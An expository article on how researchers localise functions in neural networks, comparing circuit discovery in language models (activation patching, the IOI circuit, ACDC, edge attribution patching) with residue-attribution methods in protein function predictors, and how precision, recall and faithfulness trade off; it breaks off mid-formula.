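# Precision versus breadth in localising functional components in neural networks

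## What does it mean to locate a function, and how can the location be wrong?

Localising a function in a neural network means identifying the parts of the network that carry it out. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well on examples. Nobody decides in advance which part will deal with grammar, arithmetic or names, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have to find out afterwards. They usually produce a list of parts, which can be wrong because it omits parts that contribute to the function or includes parts that don't. A strict cutoff shortens the list and makes omissions more likely, while a lenient one lets in irrelevant parts. Biologists can make the same two errors when they predict which amino acids in a protein bind other molecules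 or catalyse reactions.

Neuroscientists asked this question first, about brains. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods for studying brains and artificial networks, neuroscientists usually start with a contrast. They record brain activity while people look at faces and then at objects, and note which regions respond more to faces. But this shows only a correlation, since a region can be active during a task without contributing to it. For causal evidence, neuroscientists study brain damage. If an injury to region A impairs function X but not Y, and an injury to region B impairs Y but not X, the two functions probably rely on different tissue. Causal experiments are easier in artificial networks. Researchers can silence any part and undo the damage exactly. They can also replace a part's activity on one input with its activity on another, which is often technically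 infeasible in a brain.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model keeps one long vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream does no computation itself. Each layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map, does its computation, and "writes" by adding the result back to the stream.

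Attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and the heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tried many of these methods, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers.

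Because writing is addition, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something deletes it. Elhage and colleagues describe this using virtual weights, the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. These show how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A transformer can therefore also be treated as a graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the now-standard form, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one of them reads what another wrote.

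A component is any part of the network that the analyst treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or, at a finer grain, a single neuron. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another component. A circuit is a subset of the components and edges that is proposed to carry out a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an operational term because what a researcher discovers varies with how she draws the graph, selects edges and measures success.

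*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task that recurs throughout this literature. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end in "Mary". A model can solve the task by collecting the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time.

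The choice of score partly determines which components can be found. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because a component that raises "Mary" and "John" equally leaves it unchanged. The score therefore detects only the components that favour one name over the other, and misses those that make the model predict a name in the first place.

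### Removing a part and restoring it

The simplest causal experiment is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model as usual, and records how far the score falls. The substitute can be zero, but Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still signalled that there was a name at some position, but no longer which name. Another method, resampling, substitutes the component's output on some other input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose resampling for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, arguing that the component then takes only values that it would really take.

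Resampling is one form of activation patching. In the IOI case, the researcher pairs the clean sentence above with a corrupted one, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", whose right answer is "John". They run the model on each sentence and save the output of every component. They then run it again on one of the sentences, replacing a single component's output with the value saved from the other, and measure how much the logit difference changes. They repeat this for every component of interest. To test an edge, they change the signal only where it arrives at one particular receiver, and all other receivers get the original.

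What such a sweep can find depends on the corrupted sentence. Patching detects only components whose output differs between the two sentences, so it misses a head that behaves identically on both, however much that head contributes. Swapping the giver, as above, reveals the components that track which name is the indirect object. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes like this for exploring, and wide ones, such as replacing all the names, for confirming that a proposed circuit covers everything relevant.

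The direction of the copying also affects which components an experiment finds. Noising copies the corrupted value into the clean run, and a fall in the score shows that the component was necessary. Denoising copies the clean value into the corrupted run, and a recovery shows that the component was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a small example. Suppose component C passes a signal on only if both A and B deliver it, an AND arrangement. Noising either A or B alone breaks the behaviour, so a sweep of single noising experiments finds both. Denoising only one of them has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, an OR arrangement, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either one has no effect because the other still delivers the signal.

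Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generalise the example in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They add an ADDER arrangement, in which contributions sum, and argue that noising recovers all the parts of AND and ADDER arrangements but not of OR, whereas denoising recovers all the parts of OR and ADDER but not of AND. Their proof covers the simple case in which C feeds directly into the output. They observe that most circuit-discovery methods rely on noising. If they are right, these methods tend to miss redundant parts.

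Redundancy of this kind does occur. When Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the remaining name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Compensation is not always this complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from other work that backup components restore about 70% of a lost effect. An experimenter would still detect the remaining 30% if her cutoff were below 30% of the true effect.

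A component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour and still be only a cross-section of the circuit. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which produces "Prize" from the pair. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything upstream of it. To show that a set of components is sufficient on its own, the researcher has to corrupt everything outside the set at once and check that the behaviour survives. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, requires that patching restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, and that the effect carry over to examples not used in the search.

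### Counting the errors against a known answer

Suppose now that the right answer is available, for instance because engineers built the function into the network. Call the units that a method selects S and the units that really carry out the function F. Three ratios then describe the result:

precision = (units in both S and F) / (units in S)

recall = (units in both S and F) / (units in F)

specificity = (units in neither S nor F) / (units not in F)

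Suppose a network has 100 components, 10 of which implement the function. Method A returns 5 components, all correct, while Method B returns 40, including all 10 correct ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Components selected | 5 | 40 |
| Correct selections | 5 | 10 |
| Irrelevant selections | 0 | 30 |
| Precision | 5/5 = 100% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Recall | 5/10 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Specificity | 90/90 = 100% | 60/90 = 67% |

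Whether A or B is better depends on the researcher's aim. Someone who wants to study each component by hand will prefer A, and someone who wants to be sure of including the whole function will prefer B. A and B are often the same method with different cutoffs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline, which first scores every component or edge and then selects a subset. The same scores can therefore give a short list or a long one, depending on how many the researcher selects.

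Specificity makes any method look better than it is when the function involves only a small share of the network's components. Suppose the same 10 components are in a network of 10,000, and Method B again returns 40 components, including all 10. Precision is still 25%, but specificity rises to 99.7%, only because there are many more irrelevant components to leave out.

### Scoring a circuit without an answer key

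For a function that a language model learned by itself there is no F to compare with. Mueller and colleagues say as much: with the true circuit in hand they could compute precision and recall, and without it they need a score based on behaviour. The usual choice is faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. In their version,

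f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N the full model, ∅ the model with every component ablated, and m the task score, here the logit difference. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a value of 1 that it matches the full one.

The full model scored 3.56 on IOI, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues published scored 0.46 less, so m(C) is 3.10. If the fully ablated model has no preference between the names, m(∅) is 0 and f = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If it keeps a preference of, say, 0.56, then f = 2.54 / 3.00 = 0.85. The value of f can also exceed 1, because some heads reduce the preference for the right name and a circuit that omits them can score higher than the full model.

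Faithfulness measures neither precision nor recall. The entire network has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so a highly faithful circuit can contain any number of irrelevant components. It can also omit relevant ones. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and needs only one of them. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

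To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues introduced completeness, the counterpart of recall, which requires that the circuit leave out no part of the function. They test whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same components are ablated in both. Writing F(·) for the average logit difference, |F(C∖K) − F(N∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit C, where N is the full model and ∖K means "with K ablated". In the example, let the circuit be C₁ and let K be all of C₁. Ablating K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and performs as before, so the large gap exposes the omission. Their circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire score, so the circuit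 was less complete than the milder tests had suggested.

Chen and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. They remove the circuit from the model and check whether it then fails at the task. This test misses a different kind of error. When a behaviour needs both of two components (an AND arrangement), deleting either one breaks it, so a circuit that contains only one of them still passes.

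Minimality, the counterpart of precision, requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. Wang and colleagues test whether, for each component v, there is some set K of other components whose prior removal makes v matter, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Removing only one component at a time would make both C₁ and C₂ look unnecessary, since each compensates for the loss of the other. Every head in their circuit passed the test, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the model's score.

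A circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any single component stops it from matching the model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three components, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The circuit no longer matches the model if any one of them is removed, but it does match if v₂ and v₃ are removed together, leaving only v₁. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would keep all three.

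## What do proteins show when the functional residues are known?

Biologists know which parts of many proteins carry out their function, but there is no comparable reference for the functions that language models learn. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain, and usually only a small share of them are directly involved in its function. These form the functional site, such as the pocket that holds another molecule or the handful of residues that catalyse a reaction. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict a protein's function, then used attribution methods, which score each residue's contribution to the prediction, to find out which residues the network relied on. They can then check the high-scoring residues against the known site.

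### How biologists find functional residues

Evidence about which residues are functional comes mainly from two kinds of experiment. Biologists can determine the protein's three-dimensional structure with its partner molecule attached and see which residues touch the partner. They can also replace a residue with a different amino acid and measure whether the protein still works. This method, called mutagenesis, is the counterpart of ablation in a neural network, and its results need similarly careful interpretation. If activity disappears, the residue may have taken part in the reaction, or it may only have held the protein in shape.

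Curators collect the results in databases. BioLiP lists residues that bind ligands, which are molecules that attach to a protein. The Mechanism and Catalytic Site Atlas (M-CSA) lists catalytic residues that curators took one by one from the enzyme literature. InterPro covers more kinds of site, including active sites, binding sites and conserved motifs.

Labels for whole proteins are far easier to obtain than labels for individual residues. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a standard vocabulary of functions, such as "DNA binding". Each GO label carries a code for its supporting evidence, which may be a direct assay, the behaviour of a mutant or an automatic inference by software. In *Structure-based protein function prediction using graph convolutional networks*, Gligorijević, Renfrew and colleagues (2021) trained a model on both experimental and automatic labels but tested it only on proteins with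 experimentally confirmed labels. They estimated that about 0.5% of the proteins in UniProt, a database of over 100 million protein sequences, were manually annotated.

The annotations are incomplete, so a residue without one may have no role or may not have been tested. If a method marks a functional residue that has not been annotated, the comparison counts it as an error, so the measured precision can be too low. The measured recall covers only the sites that biologists have found so far.

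### Tracing a prediction back to residues

Gligorijević and colleagues built DeepFRI, a network that predicts a protein's function from its sequence and structure. The structure enters as a contact map, a graph that links any two residues whose central carbon atoms lie within 10 ångströms of each other. A language model trained on about 10 million protein sequences first turns each residue into a list of features. Three graph-convolution layers then update each residue's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. The network then adds up the features over the whole chain and computes a probability for each function. Its training labels give the functions of whole proteins, without marking which residues form the functional site.

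To locate the residues behind a prediction, Gligorijević and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition. Let F(k,i) be the value of feature k at residue i in the last convolutional layer, and y the network's output for the function in question. Grad-CAM first computes how strongly the output responds to each feature, and then scores each residue by the features it has:

w(k) = Σᵢ ∂y / ∂F(k,i)

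score(i) = max(0, Σₖ w(k) · F(k,i))

Suppose two features have weights 2 and −1. A residue with feature values 3 and 1 scores 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, and a residue with values 1 and 1 scores 1. A residue with values 0 and 2 would score −2, which the formula sets to 0. Implementations vary, and the one in *Hierarchical graph transformer with contrastive learning for protein function prediction* keeps a separate gradient for each residue instead of summing over the chain.

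Grad-CAM tends to produce broad maps for two reasons. Its formulas give a score to every residue whose weighted sum is positive, however many there are. Information also spreads between residues before the last layer, and Gligorijević and colleagues note that three layers or fewer can carry it across the complete structure. A residue can therefore score highly in the last layer because of information that came from its neighbours.

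Excitation Backpropagation gives the chosen output a relevance of 1 and works backwards from there. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their activation multiplied by the connecting weight, and inputs connected by a negative weight receive nothing. For example, a unit with relevance 1 might have three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3 and weights 3, 2 and −1. The products are 6, 2 and −3, so the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The procedure repeats layer by layer until the relevance reaches the residues. Because the total is fixed, one residue can gain relevance only if others lose it, which favours short lists of residues.

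PGExplainer trains a second, small network to explain the original model's predictions. For each contact between two residues, the small network takes the features of both and outputs a probability of keeping that contact. The original model then runs on the graph with each contact weighted by its probability. Training adjusts the small network to preserve the original prediction while penalising it for keeping many contacts. After training on many proteins, it can score a new one in a single pass. It scores contacts, so the analyst has to convert the results into scores for residues. The size of the penalty partly determines how broad the explanation is, much as a cutoff does for a ranked list.

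*Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019) adapted Grad-CAM and Excitation Backpropagation to graphs and proposed three measures for comparing such methods. Fidelity is how much the prediction changes when the parts of the graph marked by the explanation are hidden. Contrastivity is how much the explanation changes between predicted classes, and sparsity is how little of the graph it marks. An analyst can compute all three without knowing the functional site.

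### Sparse maps and correct maps

In *DeepFRI Demystified*, Krishna, Simon and Kohli (2025) applied Grad-CAM, Excitation Backpropagation and PGExplainer to DeepFRI's predictions for 124 binding proteins outside its training set. They compared the methods by sparsity, on a scale from 0 (every residue has some weight in the explanation) to 1 (no residue has any). Grad-CAM's mean sparsity was a third of PGExplainer's and a seventeenth of Excitation Backpropagation's. They conclude that Grad-CAM is robust but localises imprecisely, that Excitation Backpropagation gives a clear yes or no for each residue but may miss weaker contributions, and that PGExplainer lies between them and can pick out individual catalytic residues.

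The ratios put rough upper limits on two of the mean sparsity scores, although Krishna and colleagues don't calculate them. Sparsity can't exceed 1, so a 17-fold gap means Grad-CAM's mean is at most 0.06. PGExplainer's is three times as high, so it is at most 0.18. The paper gives no formula for the score, but if it is the share of residues with no weight, which fits the two ends of the scale, then PGExplainer gave some weight to at least 82% of residues on average. Most of those weights would have to be very small for PGExplainer to pick out individual residues, and the sparsity score doesn't show whether they are.

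A more serious problem is that sparsity measures how few residues a method marks, not whether they are correct. For example, in a protein of 330 residues with 10 in its functional site, a method might mark 32 residues, of which 8 are correct.

- Recall is 8/10 = 80%.
- Specificity is 296/320 = 92.5%, since 24 of the 320 irrelevant residues are marked.
- Precision is 8/32 = 25%.

Sparsity is 1 − 32/330 = 0.90. A method that marked 32 residues, all outside the site, would have the same sparsity but zero precision and recall. Krishna and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the 124 proteins, so their comparison shows how broad the three maps are but not which is the most accurate. The detailed evidence on accuracy comes from two proteins.

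In one of them, ARF6, all three methods correctly marked the stretch of residues that holds the phosphate groups of GTP, a small molecule that switches the protein on. Krishna and colleagues treat this agreement as cross-validation, and it does make it more likely that DeepFRI relied on that stretch. But all three methods were applied to the same network, so they would also mark the same wrong region if the network relied on one.

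The other protein is the lac repressor, which binds DNA and blocks the genes for digesting lactose. DeepFRI predicted its functions correctly, but the 13 residues that Grad-CAM ranked highest correspond to a sheet that stabilises the fold and has no direct role in the protein's function. Krishna and colleagues say DeepFRI favoured structural over functional residues in more than half of the proteins they examined, but they don't report scores against annotated sites to support the figure.

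They then tested whether DeepFRI depended on the marked residues. When they replaced the top-ranked ones with the least similar amino acids, the prediction and its confidence stayed the same. They continued down the ranking, and DeepFRI misclassified the protein only after 206 mutations in a chain of 330 residues. In 50 other trials, they chose residues at random, favouring those with higher scores, and the prediction changed after about 75 mutations.

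This result is strange because, if the ranking reflected importance to the model, mutating residues from the top down should be about the quickest way to break the prediction. Instead, it took nearly three times as long as following a noisy version of the same ranking. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the residues differ little in actual importance, and that DeepFRI keeps averaging over local neighbourhoods until enough of them have changed. Mutations in ranked order may also cluster in a few neighbourhoods, while random draws affect more of them. A run with mutations in a completely random order would show whether the Grad-CAM scores helped at all, but they report none. As it stands, the experiment is evidence against Grad-CAM's ranking on this protein and provides no evidence about the other two methods.

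### Scoring a ranking when the site is small

AUROC and AUPRC summarise the quality of a whole ranking of residues without a chosen cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen residue in the site ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, whatever the size of the site. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking also has an AUPRC of 1, but a random ranking's AUPRC is roughly the fraction of residues in the site, which is 0.03 for 10 residues in 330.

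AUROC and average precision can differ widely when the target is rare. Suppose a method ranks 30 irrelevant residues first, then the 10 site residues, then the remaining 290. Testing the top 30 in the laboratory would find none of the site residues. Yet each site residue outranks 290 of the 320 others, so the AUROC is high, at 0.91. Precision is 1/31 at the first site residue and 10/40 at the last, and the average over all 10 is 0.15.

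If the chain were ten times as long, with 300 irrelevant residues ranked above the same 10 site residues, the AUROC would still be 0.91, since each site residue would still outrank about 91% of the others, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.02. AUROC, like specificity, depends on the share of irrelevant residues that a method gets wrong, while AUPRC depends on the number. Comparing AUPRC values across datasets is therefore misleading unless the sites are equally rare. A common remedy is enrichment, the AUPRC divided by the share of residues that belong to the site.

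### Results against annotated sites

Wang, Shi and Oliver (2025), in *BioBlobs*, made localisation part of the prediction. Their network, also called BioBlobs, picks a few seed residues and builds a "blob" around each from residues within a fixed distance, typically about 12 ångströms. A learned score sets how strongly each nearby residue belongs to the blob, and the network predicts the protein's function from the blobs alone. Wang, Shi and Oliver trained it using only labels for whole proteins. They added a penalty that favours compact blobs, because blobs otherwise tend to include many of the residues within range.

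In a test on structural families, raising the penalty shrank the average blob from about 15 residues to 1.3, while accuracy stayed within the variation between training runs. Prediction accuracy therefore can't show how large a site should be. The result also doesn't show that so few residues determine a protein's structural family. BioBlobs takes its features from a protein language model such as ESM2, which can already encode context from the whole protein, so a single residue's features may summarise much of the chain.

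VenusX, a benchmark built on InterPro annotations, provides four kinds of known site for comparison. On active sites, with ESM2 features, BioBlobs reached an AUROC of 0.886 and an AUPRC of 0.235, compared with 0.050 for random scores. For a site of n residues, about a quarter of the n top-ranked residues were correct. Ranking residues by how densely other residues surround them, which uses no information about function, gave an AUROC of 0.795 but an AUPRC of only 0.121. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the output's gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, did worse than the density ranking on both measures (0.656 and 0.083).

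On ligand-binding sites, BioBlobs had a higher AUROC than attention pooling, a simpler network that learns one weight per residue (0.831 against 0.793), but a lower AUPRC (0.207 against 0.246). Its lead also depended on the language model. With SaProt, which uses structure as well as sequence, BioBlobs led on every measure for all four kinds of site. The benchmark's standard split allows the same protein in both training and test data, so all these figures may be somewhat too high, although the methods were tested on the same proteins.

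Wang, Shi and Oliver also trained a version with residue annotations, which steers the seeds towards known sites. For this version they measured how well the best-matching blobs overlap with each site:

| Kind of site | Typical site size (residues) | Typical blob size (residues) | Best recall | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sites | 12 | 8.0 | 48% | 75% |
| Ligand-binding sites | 13 | 17.5 | 67% | 62% |
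| Conserved sites | 15 | 17.0 | 58% | 60% |
| Motifs | 42 | 14.8 | 36% | 86% |

As with motifs, blobs much smaller than the functional site contained mostly correct residues but missed most of the site. Blobs slightly larger than the site had similar recall and precision. These figures overstate the method's performance because they come from the blobs that best matched the annotations, chosen separately for recall and for precision. They still show the trade-off on real sites, and the rows differ mainly in the size of the selected region.

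Catalytic sites are a harder test because they contain few residues. Wang, Shi and Oliver trained BioBlobs to predict which type of reaction an enzyme catalyses, and compared its blobs with the catalytic residues listed in M-CSA. The table gives medians over 74 enzymes that were not similar to any in BioBlobs' training data.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.021 | 1.4× |
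| DeepFRI with Grad-CAM | 0.522 | 0.025 | 1.4× |
| Burial in the structure | 0.646 | 0.025 | 1.7× |
| Attention within ESM2 | 0.753 | 0.067 | 4.2× |
| Sparse autoencoder on ESM2 | 0.790 | 0.114 | 6.2× |
| BioBlobs | 0.913 | 0.159 | 10.7× |
| Linear probe trained on catalytic residues | 0.978 | 0.573 | 28.5× |

(Random scores can exceed 1× because average precision over a few residues in a finite chain need not equal their share of it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units.)

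BioBlobs did best among the methods trained without catalytic-residue labels. Its blobs held 4% of all residues and 48% of the catalytic ones, so a residue inside a blob was 12 times as likely to be catalytic as an average residue. At these rates, in an enzyme with 330 residues, 5 of them catalytic, BioBlobs would select about 13 residues, of which 2 or 3 would be catalytic, a precision of about 18%. About four in five selections would be wrong, which is hard to tell from the AUROC of 0.913.

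Wang, Shi and Oliver trained the linear probe, a simple classifier, on ESM2's features with the catalytic residues as labels. Its AUPRC of 0.573 means that the features contain information about these residues that the probe can use, and that the methods that don't use these labels recover only part of it.

DeepFRI with Grad-CAM did no better than random scores here, which conflicts with the original paper. Gligorijević and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.81 against an earlier version of the catalytic atlas, using 38 enzymes, all from reaction classes on which DeepFRI was trained. Wang, Shi and Oliver used a different set of enzymes, and where DeepFRI lacked the right class, they substituted a broader class or DeepFRI's top prediction. They also kept negative scores that the original formula sets to zero. Any of these differences could have lowered the result, and neither paper tests which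 one did. The later comparison is more informative in that it reports AUPRC and scores many methods on the same enzymes, but the AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.522 are too far apart to treat either as DeepFRI's typical performance.

### What the protein uses and what the model uses

When high-scoring residues lie outside the known site, either the attribution method failed to find what the model relied on, or the model relied on something other than the site. Gligorijević and colleagues warned that the second can happen for certain binding functions, where Grad-CAM marks regions shared by proteins with the same function instead of the residues that bind. They explained that a network learns whatever easy features give it high accuracy. A conserved region can be such a feature, because it can identify a protein family even if it doesn't touch the ligand.

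Annotated residues test an attribution method fairly only if the model bases its prediction on them, so low precision against the annotations doesn't by itself show that the method is wrong. This complicates the comparison with language models. A researcher who looks for a circuit in GPT-2 wants to know which components the model uses, and there is no separate object, like a protein, whose functional parts could differ from those.

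Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations separately in *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*. An allergen is a protein that triggers an allergic reaction, and its epitopes are the stretches the immune system recognises. The researchers trained a classifier on top of a small version of ESM2 to tell allergens from other proteins. It did this very well, with an AUROC of 0.970 on 1,377 test proteins. They then scored the residues of 61 other allergens and compared the scores with epitopes from the Immune Epitope Database, which collects published experimental results.

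Integrated gradients reached an AUROC of 0.476 and an AUPRC of 0.257, compared with 0.501 and 0.267 for random scores. Occlusion, which hides one residue at a time and measures how far the prediction falls, reached 0.496 and 0.264. Two other classifiers had similar results, and no attribution from any of the three classifiers was significantly better than chance. The epitopes covered about a quarter of each protein on average, so a rare target can't explain these results.

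The scores missed the epitopes, but they did identify residues that mattered to the classifier. When Yao and colleagues masked the 40% of residues with the highest integrated-gradients scores, the predicted probability of being an allergen fell by an average of 0.238 over the 61 proteins. Masking the same number of random residues, a control that the lac repressor experiment lacked, raised it by 0.023. They chose 40% after trying nine levels because it gave a clear fall in the largest number of proteins, so the average fall may slightly overstate the effect, but the difference from random masking is still large.

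To see what the classifier relied on instead, Yao and colleagues used software to replace each residue in turn with each of the 19 other amino acids. Changes in electric charge had larger effects than swaps between chemically similar amino acids, and replacing glycine lowered the prediction most. Mutations outside the epitopes had slightly larger effects than mutations inside them, by 0.0009 on average. They conclude that the classifier depends on general chemical properties and composition. The data fit that conclusion, but changing one residue at a time could miss features that depend on several residues together.

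The epitope annotations are incomplete. They cover only continuous stretches of the chain, while some antibodies recognise residues that come together when the protein folds, and well-studied allergens have more entries than obscure ones. Some residues counted as errors may be undiscovered epitopes. But a very large number of annotations would have to be missing to hide a strong match between the attributions and the epitopes, and another part of the study suggests that the existing annotations contain a usable signal. Yao and colleagues added a second output to the network and trained it directly on epitope residues. On the same 61 proteins, it reached an AUROC of 0.634 and an AUPRC of 0.372, well above chance. The allergen classifier trained alongside it became no more accurate, and its attributions moved no closer to the epitopes.

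## How do circuit-discovery methods decide how much to include?

Researchers found the first circuits in language models by testing components by hand and judging which effects were large enough to count. Automated methods replace most of that judgement with a setting, such as a threshold, a number of edges or a penalty, but someone still has to choose its value.

### The IOI circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small backwards from the output. They used path patching, which applies activation patching to the direct connection between a head and a chosen receiver. With the output logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect on the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then treated those heads as receivers, looked for the heads that influenced them, and continued back to the heads that detect the repeated name. They ended with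 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
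| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

In the sentence about Mary and John, the duplicate token and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" instead.

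Wang and colleagues chose the 26 heads in their circuit partly by hand. They kept the eight backup heads because these had effects above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary, and they included three heads whose attention patterns were less clear than those of the others in their class. Their conference abstract gives 28 heads instead. They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three unclear ones. This smaller circuit was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. They preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one did worse on the milder tests of completeness.

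The search covered only attention heads and left all the MLP layers in place. The model still performed well when any single MLP layer except the first was ablated, but it could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were ablated together. The model therefore needs at least some of its MLP layers, and the 26 heads are a proposal only about which attention heads matter.

How large the IOI circuit looks depends on the unit counted. It contains 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of the head-position pairs, since most heads in the circuit matter at one token position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) translated the circuit into 1,041 edges. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in the whole graph, so the circuit contains about 3% of them. The total is this large partly because each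 head has separate inputs for its query and key, which determine where it attends, and its value, which determines what it copies. The circuit has become the usual reference for IOI, although Conmy and colleagues warn that such hand-made references probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It compares the full model G with a shrinking circuit H by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities:

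D(G‖H) = Σ G(t) · ln(G(t) / H(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.09. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted inputs and save the signal on every edge.
2. Let H be the entire graph, and go through its components from the output back to the input.
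3. At each component, take the incoming edges one by one and replace the signal on edge e with its corrupted value.
4. If D(G‖H∖e) − D(G‖H) < τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

Raising the threshold τ makes the circuit smaller but makes its output differ more from the model's, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC returned 68 edges for this task, all of which human analysts had already identified.

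The test applies to one removal at a time, so small losses can add up. With τ = 0.01, a hundred removals that each fall just short of the threshold can together raise the divergence by almost 1. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead require the total divergence D(G‖H∖e) to stay below τ, which caps the accumulated loss. However, edges near the output are tested first, and removing them can use most of the allowed divergence, leaving less for edges near the input.

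The order of testing matters in ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' version, too, and they report one case in which it changed the result. When two edges form an OR arrangement, for example, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the order determines which half of the mechanism the circuit contains.

Components that work against the right answer are also easy to miss. When ACDC uses the logit difference as its score, removing a negative name mover's edge improves the score, so ACDC removes the edge at any threshold. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads with this score. KL divergence measures any departure from the model's original output, including an improvement, but with it they still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds, which keep many other edges.

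ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, which is slow for large models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, tried to speed it up by rounding the model's numbers from 32 bits to 8, but this made the circuits much worse. The smallest step they give for their 8-bit format is 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. ACDC's thresholds are probably smaller than that, so an edge with a weak effect can't be told apart from one with no effect. Keeping full precision for just the head under test largely solved the problem and cut the running time by up to 80%.

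### Ranking edges by estimated effect

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided the separate runs by estimating every edge's effect at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), needs two forward passes, one on the clean input and one on the corrupted input, and one backward pass to compute gradients. If L is the task score and e the signal on an edge, then

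score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

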